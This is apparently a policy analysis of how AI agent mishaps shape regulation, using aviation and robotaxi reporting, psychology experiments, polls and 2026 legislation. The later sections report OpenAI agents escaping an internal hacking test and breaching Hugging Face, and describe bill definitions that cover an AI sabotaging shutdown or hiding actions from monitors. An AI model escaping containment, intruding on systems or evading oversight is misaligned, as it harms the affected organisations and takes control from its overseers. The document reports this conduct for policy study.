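| The Army's near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 of 24 |

The largest number covers only 1.6% of 944,179 commercial flights, and pilots in many of those encounters may have seen each other and kept apart legally. The 85 closest encounters are more worrying. They happened twice a month on average, and every one involved an aeroplane coming in to land.

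The reports also described the problem behind the collision. In April 2024, an airline pilot told NASA about passing roughly 300 feet above a helicopter that controllers hadn't mentioned, and suggested better separation between landing aircraft and helicopters on the river. Pilots had also reported helicopters flying above their permitted height. Investigators later checked 523 helicopter flights along the part of the route where the collision happened and found that 260 had exceeded the limit at least once.

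### Why nobody acted on the records

One commonly used safety measure made Reagan National look better than average. Airliners carry a system that orders pilots to climb or descend when a collision seems imminent. Near Reagan National, these orders occurred 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, and the airport ranked 114th among 257. But the system gives no orders below about 900 feet, so the rate did not reflect the danger just above the river.

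The FAA held the radar data but hadn't used it to track how close aircraft came to each other. Its software flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed them mainly to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none as a near collision. In 2022, the FAA also tried a process for finding patterns in such encounters, but stopped after three months to revise it.

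Other organisations had only part of the information. The airline couldn't see the FAA's radar analysis. Helicopter operators often didn't know that their aircraft had set off a warning in an airliner's cockpit, and one changed its procedures after learning this from the NTSB's inquiry. The Army did not collect flight data from its helicopters to monitor safety, and its pilots in the brigade responsible had filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision.

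After a near miss in 2013, controllers at the airport formed a working group on helicopters. Tower staff used safety reports to identify hotspots, including the place where the aircraft later collided, and proposed changes to the helicopter charts, but the FAA's air traffic organisation resisted. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, Price (2026) adds that staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues. The NTSB named the FAA's failure to act on recommendations as part of the probable cause.

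Officials had thousands of warnings before the collision, and their reporting system was one of the best in any industry. The case therefore doesn't fit the idea that rarer harm leaves officials without warnings. They lacked an agreed definition of "too close" and a person with both the data and the power to move a helicopter route. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA write such a definition, publish a database of close encounters, and promptly tell everyone involved in one.

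Sixteen years of good safety may also have reduced outside pressure for rules. The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026) quotes Hamaad Raza, whose wife died on the flight, as saying the industry's record had given him "blind trust" in American aviation. One person's account can't show what the public thought, but it is a plausible example of how a good safety record could weaken demand for regulation.

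### What Congress had enacted by late 2026

The FAA acted first, and it didn't need a new law to do so. It restricted the airspace immediately after the collision, and in March 2025 it removed the relevant part of the helicopter route from its charts.

Congress also had a known remedy in ADS-B In, a receiver that shows pilots the traffic around them. Many aircraft broadcast their position but don't carry this receiver. The NTSB had recommended it since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA told the NTSB that it would not pursue additional requirements.

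The Senate passed a bill that required the receivers and removed most of the military exemption. In February 2026, the House of Representatives voted for it by 264 to 133, one vote short of the two-thirds needed under the procedure it used. Republicans were divided, and the Defense Department was concerned about broadcasting the location of military aircraft. In April, the House passed its own, more flexible bill by 396 to 10, as AVweb's *House Passes ALERT Act* (2026) reported.

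The two chambers then negotiated for months. An Army investigation released in October supported requiring wider use of the equipment in crowded airspace, which strengthened the Senate's position. On 17 November, committee leaders announced an agreement in principle on civilian aircraft. AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (2026) reported that the military provisions were still unresolved. If Congress doesn't pass a bill before its term ends in January 2027, legislators must start again.

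Congress did appropriate $12.5 billion in July 2025 to modernise air traffic control, mainly for telecommunications, radar and control centres. The collision strengthened the case, but much of the equipment was old and needed replacing anyway. By the end of October 2026, the FAA had paid out about $1.1 billion, less than 9% of the total, according to figures in MeriTalk's *Duffy Prioritizes Network, Cloud, and Automation in $50.1B FAA Request*.

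Twenty-two months after a disaster that killed 67 people near the Capitol, Congress had paid for equipment but had not enacted the main safety requirement. Conditions for passing a law were unusually good, because investigators knew the cause, experts had recommended a remedy for years, the victims' families organised and kept lobbying, and almost everyone in Congress voted for some version of the bill. The obstacle was a powerful institution with a specific objection. Regulation proposed after a serious agent failure would probably face several such objections, from developers, their customers and the military agencies that use AI.

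### Robotaxis: rules that count small crashes

Robotaxis are the closest comparison with AI agents, because an AI system does the driving and its developer must report its crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, introduced this requirement in June 2021, three years after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. No single crash triggered it. NHTSA already had the legal power to demand reports about possible vehicle defects, so it issued an order without needing a vote in Congress.

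NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) is the current version. It applies to named companies, and covers both cars that drive themselves and cars whose software steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A company must report a crash within five days if the software was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and one of the following happened:

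- Someone died or went to hospital.
- A vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car.
- An airbag deployed.
- A truck had to tow a vehicle away (for self-driving cars only).

Self-driving companies must also send federal regulators monthly reports of lesser crashes if the likely damage exceeds $1,000. Even below that amount, they must report a crash if their car was the only vehicle involved or struck something, such as a bollard. A news story or customer complaint is enough to start the deadline, even if the company hasn't verified the crash. Late, incomplete or false reports can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, and up to about $139 million for a related series.

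The low threshold keeps reports coming when serious crashes are rare, though most of those reports would never have interested a journalist. The threshold is far lower than those in the new reporting laws for the most capable AI models. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) noted that NHTSA had used the reports to encourage several voluntary recalls of self-driving equipment.

The order covers only crashes that involve a physical impact, so a car that runs a red light and hits nothing doesn't count. NHTSA publishes most of each report, but companies may ask it to withhold the description of what happened, the software version, and whether the car was operating under the conditions it was designed for. The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so calculating a crash rate requires mileage from another source. NHTSA also warns that several companies may report the same crash.

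### The 2025 changes

In late 2024, Reuters reported that a transition team for President-elect Trump had recommended abolishing the reporting order (Consumer Reports, *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, 2025). NHTSA kept it but loosened its requirements. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, explained that the new version replaced the one-day deadline for first reports of the most serious crashes with the five-day limit. The $1,000 threshold removed some minor crashes from the monthly reports. Consumer Reports, which had campaigned to keep the programme, complained that the changes did little about companies that underreport.

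The order also lasts only three years from April 2025, so officials will have to decide in 2028 whether to renew it. If robotaxis have become safer by then, companies can argue that the reports are no longer necessary, and an agency that wants to end the programme only has to let the order expire. A reporting rule set by Congress would be harder to remove, though it would also be harder to introduce.

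### Cruise: one collision and an incomplete account

San Francisco had many small warnings about robotaxis in 2023. Its fire department had recorded dozens of cases of robotaxis obstructing emergency crews. State regulators still voted on 10 August to let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo, a sister company of Google, expand their paid services. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the car's passenger was hurt. Cruise halved its fleet at the request of California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

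On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then began pulling over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise had video of all this. According to the law firm it hired to investigate, Cruise's staff met officials the next day and tried to play the recording, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and they didn't mention the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had not seen footage of the dragging, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits.

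Cruise had also left the dragging out of reports required by NHTSA's crash-reporting order. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. These sums were small for General Motors, which had spent over $10 billion on the business. The loss of permits and trust did far more harm. Cruise stopped operating nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024.

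The order legally required Cruise to describe the crash, so its omission was an offence, an effect that the order's designers may not have planned. Without such a requirement, a company that stays quiet about a failure may break no law. Officials could prove Cruise's omission because there was video and the victim, police and firefighters were witnesses. After an AI agent deletes or leaks data, the only detailed evidence may be logs held by the developer and customer, so a similar omission would be harder to discover.

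The reaction also depended on the company's conduct as much as the injury. A human driver had caused the first impact, and if the company had given a full account on the first day, it might have faced only a recall and some bad publicity. The case is a warning to developers against concealment, but a cautious lawyer could draw the opposite lesson, that one widely reported failure can destroy a company.

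### Waymo: safer cars and memorable failures

Waymo publishes its crash rates along with the mileage needed to calculate them. A 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver estimated that Waymo's cars had about 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had on similar roads. Waymo's own researchers wrote the paper, and the estimate is imprecise because there were so few serious crashes. But the crash counts come from reports that Waymo must file with NHTSA, so outsiders can check them.

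Individual robotaxi accidents became political issues despite good safety statistics. In October 2025, a Waymo car killed KitKat, a cat that lived at a corner shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Human drivers kill many cats with little political response, but after KitKat's death neighbours built a shrine, and Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's governing board, proposed a resolution asking California to let voters in each county decide whether to allow robotaxis.

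Waymo had more serious trouble with school buses. Drivers in the United States must stop when a school bus is letting children on or off. After a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around one, NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. The school district in Austin, Texas, used cameras on its buses to count about 20 violations by Waymo cars during the school year. Waymo recalled its software in December, but the district reported more violations after the recall, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. The same month, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA began another investigation within days. Senators questioned Waymo's safety chief about school buses at a hearing in February.

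None of the school-bus violations in Austin involved a collision, so Waymo had no duty to report them under NHTSA's order. They became known because the school district had its own cameras and a strong interest in children's safety. The case also supports the suggestion by panellists in Dublin that harm to children gets a stronger response than its severity alone would predict.

These cases suggest that mishaps don't automatically lose their political force as they become rarer. After serious crashes had become rare, a cat's death still led to a proposal in a city government. But the political response was mostly local, and the changes in how Waymo's cars behaved came from decisions by the company and by regulators using existing powers. California did pass a law in 2024 that lets police issue notices to robotaxi companies when their cars break traffic rules. For years, officers had had no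 driver to ticket. The law responded to accumulated minor problems, though Cruise's collision had helped make them prominent.

### Which small signals survived

Disasters or narrow escapes often started these reporting systems, but what has kept them running is incentives that remain after public alarm fades. Pilots send reports to NASA because a report protects them, and robotaxi companies report scraped bumpers because they face fines. Nuclear operators let INPO inspect them because another company's accident could ruin their own business. AI developers have few such incentives so far. A developer that voluntarily reports that its agent deleted a database gets no legal protection for doing so, and a competitor's failure may even bring it customers.

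The reports were useful only when they reached somebody who could act. NHTSA could press for a recall and California could suspend a permit, but the air traffic controllers who worried about helicopters could not move the helicopter route. An AI incident office with no authority over developers would risk identifying dangers without being able to get them fixed. Governments could give it the power to order fixes, or at least require developers to respond publicly to its recommendations.

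Regulators also learned about failures from sources the companies did not control. Investigators had radar data, Austin had cameras on its buses, and San Francisco's firefighters kept their own records. For agents, the closest equivalent would be activity logs that customers can keep and share without the developer's permission. Without them, a regulator would have to rely on the developer to report how often its agents fail.

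The longest-running reporting systems also benefited from early legal authority. The FAA and NHTSA could order reports because Congress had given them broad powers decades earlier, long before robotaxis existed. No US federal agency appears to have comparable power over AI agents in general. If everyday mishaps decline before an agency gets that power, the US would have to create the regulator, the reporting duty and the habit of reading the reports in response to the first serious failure, rather than over decades, as happened in these industries.

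## Experiments and polls: how people react when harms become rare

The simple model of fading attention left open how much more attention each mishap attracts when mishaps become rarer. Nobody appears to have measured this for AI agents. But psychologists have studied whether people become quicker to see a problem as it becomes less common, and pollsters have asked Americans what worries them about AI.

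### Blue dots and unethical proposals

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments with Harvard students. In the first, students looked at 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue, one at a time for half a second each, and pressed a key to say whether each dot was blue. Some students saw an even mix throughout. For the others, the share of dots from the blue half of the range began to fall after 200 dots and eventually reached 6%. These students ended up calling dots blue that they had earlier rejected, while the judgements of students who saw an even mix hardly changed.

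| Experiment | Students | Task and change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Blue dots became rare | Students called more of the ambiguous dots blue |
| 2 | 39 | The same, with a warning that blue dots would become rarer | Same effect |
| 3 | 91 | The same, but some students had instructions to stay consistent, and some of those could also win $10 | Same effect |
| 4 | 37 | Blue dots became rare gradually or all at once | Same effect |
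| 5 | 22 | Blue dots became more common | Students called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue |
| 6 | 48 | Threatening faces became rare among 800 computer-generated faces | Students called more of the faces threatening |
| 7 | 84 | Unethical proposals became rare among 240 proposals for scientific studies | Students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals |

The chance of winning money weakened the effect but didn't remove it. The last experiment is the closest to judging an agent's conduct, because students decided whether written proposals were acceptable. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, students became stricter about ambiguous ones like this.

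### What this would predict for agents

If the finding carries over, people who rarely see an agent delete a folder will start to treat smaller errors, such as a renamed file or a badly worded email, as failures. Suppose that in one year agents make 100 deletions and 100 small errors, and people count all the deletions and 20 of the small errors as failures. Later, deletions fall to 10 and small errors stay at 100, but people now count 60 of the small errors as failures. Perceived failures have then fallen from 120 to 70, or by about 40%, while deletions have fallen by 90%. Pressure for rules would decline much more slowly than the harm.

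The prediction is about the share of failures among the things a person sees, because that is what Levari and colleagues varied. It fits someone who checks an agent's work every day better than it fits newspaper readers, who see the failures and almost none of the successes. The fifth experiment also implies the reverse, that users may become more tolerant of small errors if they give agents harder work and the overall failure rate rises.

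People can also count more things as failures without wanting a law. The students had to judge every dot, but most people can ignore a story about somebody else's spreadsheet. Even people who call a renamed file a failure may not think it matters.

### Feedback reverses the effect

Students in the 2018 experiments never learned whether their answers were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues tested whether this mattered in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021). They analysed the answers of 51 online participants to a similar task, in which blue dots fell from 50% to 10% of the total. Each person did the task twice, once with feedback after every answer and once without. Without feedback, they called more dots blue as blue dots became rare, as the Harvard students had. With feedback, they called fewer dots blue. A second experiment, in which 48 people judged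 rounded and bumpy shapes, had similar results. People who had feedback first stayed cautious after it stopped and did not widen the category.

Lyu and colleagues think that people who get no feedback may notice they are answering "yes" less often and compensate by answering "yes" more readily, while people who get feedback learn that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and so become more reluctant to answer "yes".

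Employees who supervise agents get feedback on their judgments. Someone who stops an agent to check a suspicious step will usually find that the step was harmless, and after enough false alarms may stop checking. In a simulated baggage-screening task that Lyu and colleagues describe, people missed considerably more guns and knives when the share of bags containing them fell from 50% to 2%. As failures become rare, these employees might therefore report fewer problems and also miss some real ones. Members of the public seldom find out whether they judged an incident correctly, so they seem more likely to broaden what they count as a failure.

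### Rarer but more extreme failures

Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), question whether the effect is universal. They cite research in which people widened their idea of an overweight body for women but not for men as heavier bodies became rare. One possible reason is that people judge the two with different expectations. People who already think AI is dangerous might likewise widen their idea of an agent failure while others don't.

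A 2022 result from Levari, which Albrecht and Spektor discuss, is more damaging to the prediction. The effect shrank or disappeared if the rarer category also became more extreme, so that ambiguous items kept the same position within the range. The same could happen with agents if only the small mishaps become rare. A deleted folder, however rare, may look trivial next to a break-in by hundreds of agents.

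Changes in language offer some support from outside the laboratory. The psychologist Nick Haslam has argued that concepts such as bullying, trauma and prejudice have expanded over recent decades to cover milder cases, which he calls concept creep. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* describes a study of about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018, in which some of these concepts broadened. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* notes that attention to harm has grown in Western societies despite evidence that life there is becoming safer. This pattern is what Levari's experiments would predict, but greater moral concern or a change in politics could also have produced it. The broadening also took decades, whereas everyday agent mishaps are only a few years old.

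### How people react to severe and mild events

Events also differ in how strongly they affect people. Lindholm (2016), in *The Tree We Heard Fall*, describes an experiment in which 30 Finnish adults each watched one of four television news reports, about three minutes long, while sensors recorded their pulse and skin conductance. The reports covered a school shooting in Jokela, a water crisis in the town of Nokia, a severe storm and a flood. Lindholm treated the shooting and the storm as strong focusing events and the other two as weak ones. She and her co-authors had published the results in *Citizens’ Emotional and Cognitive Responses to Focusing Events* (2015).

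Viewers of the shooting report rated their negative emotions at a median of 5.07 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 3.2 or 3.3 for each of the other reports. Their pulses were also faster than those of people who watched the water crisis or the storm. The strong natural disaster didn't produce significantly stronger reactions than the weak one. Whether people had caused the event made a clear difference to viewers' emotions only when the event was strong.

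These results suggest that a severe agent failure, for which a human developer is obviously responsible, could provoke a stronger reaction than a natural disaster of similar size. An everyday mishap might provoke no stronger a reaction than a minor flood. But Lindholm also asked viewers whether institutions such as the government, the police and the media should do more in similar events. The answers did not differ significantly between the groups, so strong feelings did not lead to a clear demand for action. Median answers ranged from 2.78 for the storm to 4.00 for the flood.

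The experiment is too small to settle much. Only seven or eight people viewed each report, so Lindholm accepted a looser standard of statistical significance than usual. She also varied how serious the events were, not how often they happened, so her results can't show whether rarity itself makes an event stand out.

### Attention can fade while disasters continue

*Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) compares Google searches for 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. Public attention to hurricanes was significantly lower during the pandemic and stayed lower afterwards. The paper proposes that a flood of information, misinformation and political polarisation has made people less responsive to focusing events and to the stories that advocates tell about them.

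Each period had only six hurricanes, so the comparison could depend on which storms happened to strike. But if the explanation is right, attention per event can fall for reasons unrelated to how common the events are. A rare agent failure in 2028 would compete for attention with everything else in the news that week, including other news about AI.

Even a widely noticed disaster may not change opinions. Hurricane Helene killed more than 250 people in the south-eastern United States in 2024, but it changed neither people's views on climate change nor their intention to vote for politicians who favoured stricter climate policies, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Climate attitudes unchanged before and after Hurricane Helene* (2026). Most Americans had probably made up their minds about climate change long before the storm. Opinions about AI agents are less settled, so an equally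 deadly agent failure might change more minds.

### Does the press cover rare events more?

There is little evidence on how much coverage each event gets. In the 2010s, a category 5 hurricane, the strongest kind, got on average 4.6 times as much attention as a category 1 hurricane that caused the same number of deaths and economic damage. Category 5 storms are rarer, which fits the idea that unusual events stand out. But they are also more frightening as they approach, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

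Work on "media storms" gives a reason to expect the opposite. In a media storm, coverage rises suddenly and stays high for at least a week, and even people who don't follow the news hear about the event. According to UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?*, Boydstun and her colleagues compared pairs of similar events in which only one event caused a storm. They concluded that a storm needs a dramatic event ("heat"), space in the news ("oxygen") and "fuel", which includes similar items in recent news that help journalists present the event as part of something larger.

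On this account, everyday mishaps give journalists material for covering a severe failure. After a year of stories about deleted databases, a journalist can present a break-in by agents as the latest and worst of a series. If the small stories stop, the same break-in may look like a freak event. That would indirectly support the claim that rarer mishaps weaken the case for rules, but the effect depends on a later severe failure and on readers seeing the two kinds of failure as related.

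There seems to be no published series showing how much coverage each successive AI incident received. The AI Incident Database could supply the data, because it groups press reports by incident. A study of self-driving cars that used the database had about 7.5 reports per incident. Researchers could also use it to check whether the tenth deletion of live data by an AI agent received fewer reports than the first. They would have to allow for the severity of each deletion and the fame of the company involved.

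### Reading about an AI incident

The most useful experiment would randomly assign some participants to read about an agent failure, then compare their support for regulation with that of the other participants. No published experiment of this kind has turned up, though one may exist. Several related studies suggest what such an experiment might find.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans different messages about AI's effects on the environment. Positive messages reduced support for regulating AI. So a short text can change opinions on regulation, at least during a survey. According to a literature review in *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), support tends to rise when people learn of specific risks, such as discrimination in automated decisions.

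Personal experience may matter less than one would expect. In a field experiment, more than 1,500 American online workers had either an algorithm or a human as their boss. The experiment found no evidence that having an algorithmic boss affected workers' support for AI in public policy. If bad experiences with agents work the same way, most of them will have no political effect unless somebody turns them into a story.

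The best evidence on a real agent failure comes from focus groups run in July and August 2026 by Engagious, an American firm that tests political messages. Conservative and liberal men and women used dials to register their reactions to arguments for and against AI safety rules (Engagious, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

In the first round, the argument for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says many participants were horrified. Predictions that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible.

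This fits *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which found little strong evidence that prominent warnings about AI, including a widely publicised statement by the Center for AI Safety, had increased public interest in regulation. A concrete event seems to persuade people who are unmoved by expert warnings.

But the sessions were not an experiment, because Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random. It also changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the risks sound like science fiction. Participants in the first round had also supported all six proposed policies, including mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The break-in therefore made the danger more believable to people who already wanted the rules.

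Most participants had not heard of the break-in before the sessions, so the story had apparently not become a media storm. A severe and unprecedented agent failure could persuade people once somebody explained it to them, but weeks of news coverage had not persuaded them.

### Support for rules was already high

Polls can measure both whether voters support a policy and how much it matters to them, and the two are easy to confuse. A voter can support safety standards whenever a pollster asks and still never think about them when choosing a candidate. Support for rules was high in the year before the break-in. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) and Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) both found majorities or clear preferences for restrictions. Fox News (2026) reported that voters largely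 agreed on the need for regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) gave voters a series of choices between approaches. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about worries closer to people's own lives.

| Poll | Dates | Respondents | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 30 July to 4 August 2025 | 1,509 adults | 67% favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger rules exist; 16% opposed it |
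| Change Research | 5 to 18 February 2026 | 1,741 registered voters | Voters preferred rules even if the US might lose its lead in AI |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February to 20 March 2026 | 1,330 citizens | 49% opposed new data centres in their area; 41% of employed people worried that AI would cost them their job or working hours |
| Fox News | 15 to 18 May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | 51% wanted the US to coordinate AI regulation with other countries; 49% wanted it to act independently |
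| AI Policy Institute | 10 to 11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 78% chose mandatory standards; 8% chose no regulation |

The AI Policy Institute's margin is the most striking, but a forced choice between two options is likely to produce large majorities, and the institute wants more oversight of AI. In *The AI Safety Majority*, its web summary of the poll, voters also preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, and a temporary ban to no rules at all by 63% to 17%.

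The pattern extends beyond the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) showed people pairs of hypothetical proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Across seven countries, people strongly supported regulating AI and generally put safety first. That preference was strongest among those who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally.

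If only 8% of voters choose no regulation, few opponents remain who could change their minds after an agent failure. Support for regulation was high when visible agent mishaps were a minor part of the public record, so it probably does not depend on them. Fewer failures such as deleted databases would be unlikely to turn a majority against regulation. Any effect would be on how much voters and politicians care about the issue.

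### What voters had in mind in November

Few of the concerns in these polls have much to do with agents making mistakes. Opposition to a local data centre is partly about energy costs, and better agents wouldn't reduce it. Worry about jobs could increase as agents become more reliable, because a reliable agent is a better substitute for an employee. The Engagious participants didn't believe that AI was making them less intelligent, but they were widely worried about its effects on children's education and development.

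The November 2026 midterm elections were the clearest sign that AI had become a prominent issue for voters. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Lau and colleagues suggest that voters gave lawmakers a mandate to deal with AI.

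The exit poll can't show whether the July break-in contributed. Its question combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about electricity bills and a voter frightened by rogue agents would have given the same answer. The earlier polls in the table don't provide a baseline, because they measured what people supported or worried about, not what decided their vote. Many candidates for state office had promised to deal with data centres and digital surveillance, which suggests that local grievances were at least part of the explanation. To isolate the effect of agent failures, a pollster would need to ask voters the same question before and after a major incident, with agents, data centres, jobs and children's safety as separate answers.

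## The 2026 agent breaches and what governments did next

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models, data and code. They gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or software supply chain, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

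Governments ignored the deletion of Lemkin's database but responded to this breach, which suggests that they don't always wait for a catastrophe before acting. But this is only one case, and the response overlapped with an election campaign and several other disclosures of rogue agents.

### Policy before the breach

In the first half of 2026, the White House opposed binding rules on AI developers. A bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. On 12 February, the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June, a draft bill in the US House of Representatives proposed a three-year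 freeze on state AI laws.

Some members of Congress wanted mandatory reporting before the breach, and a House member had introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) weeks earlier, on 25 June. The breach can't have given sponsors the idea for the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill people most associate with it, because a draft is dated 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause on 21 July. The sponsors cited the breach when they introduced the bill on 23 July.

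This matches Kingdon's account of policy windows, in which advocates keep a solution ready until a problem makes it attractive. Counting the bills that followed the breach would therefore exaggerate its effect, because their sponsors might have introduced some of them anyway.

### The responses by date

| Date in 2026 | Response | Does it bind anyone? | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
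| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Not unless it becomes law | In a House committee |
| 3 September | Stop Rogue AI Act | Not unless it becomes law, and its standards would be voluntary for most organisations | Pending in the House |
| 29 September | White House accord with AI companies | No | Companies have dates for their first controls |
| 30 September | Senate hearing on rogue agents | No | Ended without agreement on next steps |
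| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an investigation of AI developers | It creates no new duty, but the FTC can enforce existing law | No known outcome |
| 1 October | AI Agent Accountability Act | Not unless it becomes law | Pending in the Senate |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force | It has no statutory authority | Recommendations due in February 2027 |
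| 9 October | The task force tells developers to disclose incidents immediately | No known penalty for ignoring it | Officials are designing a reporting process |
| 5 November | Justice Department task force on AI | It coordinates enforcement of existing law | Guidance for prosecutors announced on 3 December |
| 18 November | California's recommendations on AI safety | No, they are proposals | Awaiting action by the state |

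None of the federal responses had created a new legal duty for AI developers by early December. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, noted in late November that the proposals in Congress had not become law.

### What the bills would do

The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their systems. It would apply to systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order a shutdown. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

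The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines a covered incident to include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The definition also includes cases where no harm occurs, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down or hiding its actions from a monitor.

However, an incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled setting to find its flaws. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, although the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) claims that the bill addresses the problems the breach caused. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others, but the breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to reporting cited in Broadband Breakfast's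 *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

A regulator could reply that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment. That is a reasonable reading, but the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would have a good argument for the opposite reading. The bill would also exempt companies' reports from freedom-of-information laws, so the public might not learn about the additional failures reported to officials.

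The Stop Rogue AI Act is more relevant to everyday mishaps. The bill, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write standards for organisations that use agents. The standards would cover tamper-proof logs of what each agent did and a continuous inventory of an organisation's agents. Such logs could help a company discover why an agent had deleted its database, so a severe breach may have created an opening for rules that would also help with minor failures. But the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push federal contractors to meet them (Sabin, 2026, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*).

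Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the Senate hearing on 30 September, argued that AI developers should be liable for the harm their products cause, as other manufacturers are. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked for more public information about incidents. Several senators supported him, but *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that the hearing closed without agreement on what to do next.

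By the next day, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). It would extend the main US anti-hacking law to companies that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. According to MeriTalk, developers would face criminal and civil liability if they had reason to know that an agent could hack but did not take reasonable precautions. The bill seems to fit the Hugging Face breach better than the Kill Switch Act does, because OpenAI both developed and ran the agents and was testing their ability to hack.

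The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, may have the best prospects of any bill. It would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the same areas, including incident reporting. Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would let stricter state laws stand, and Lau and colleagues cite a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. The fight over this bill shows that a shock can build support for a federal law weaker than the state laws it replaces.

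### The White House: an accord, then a demand

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards, including independent audits and protection against AI systems that gain unintended access to other systems. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He called the accord "morally binding", but at the Senate hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal said companies could choose to stop being morally bound.

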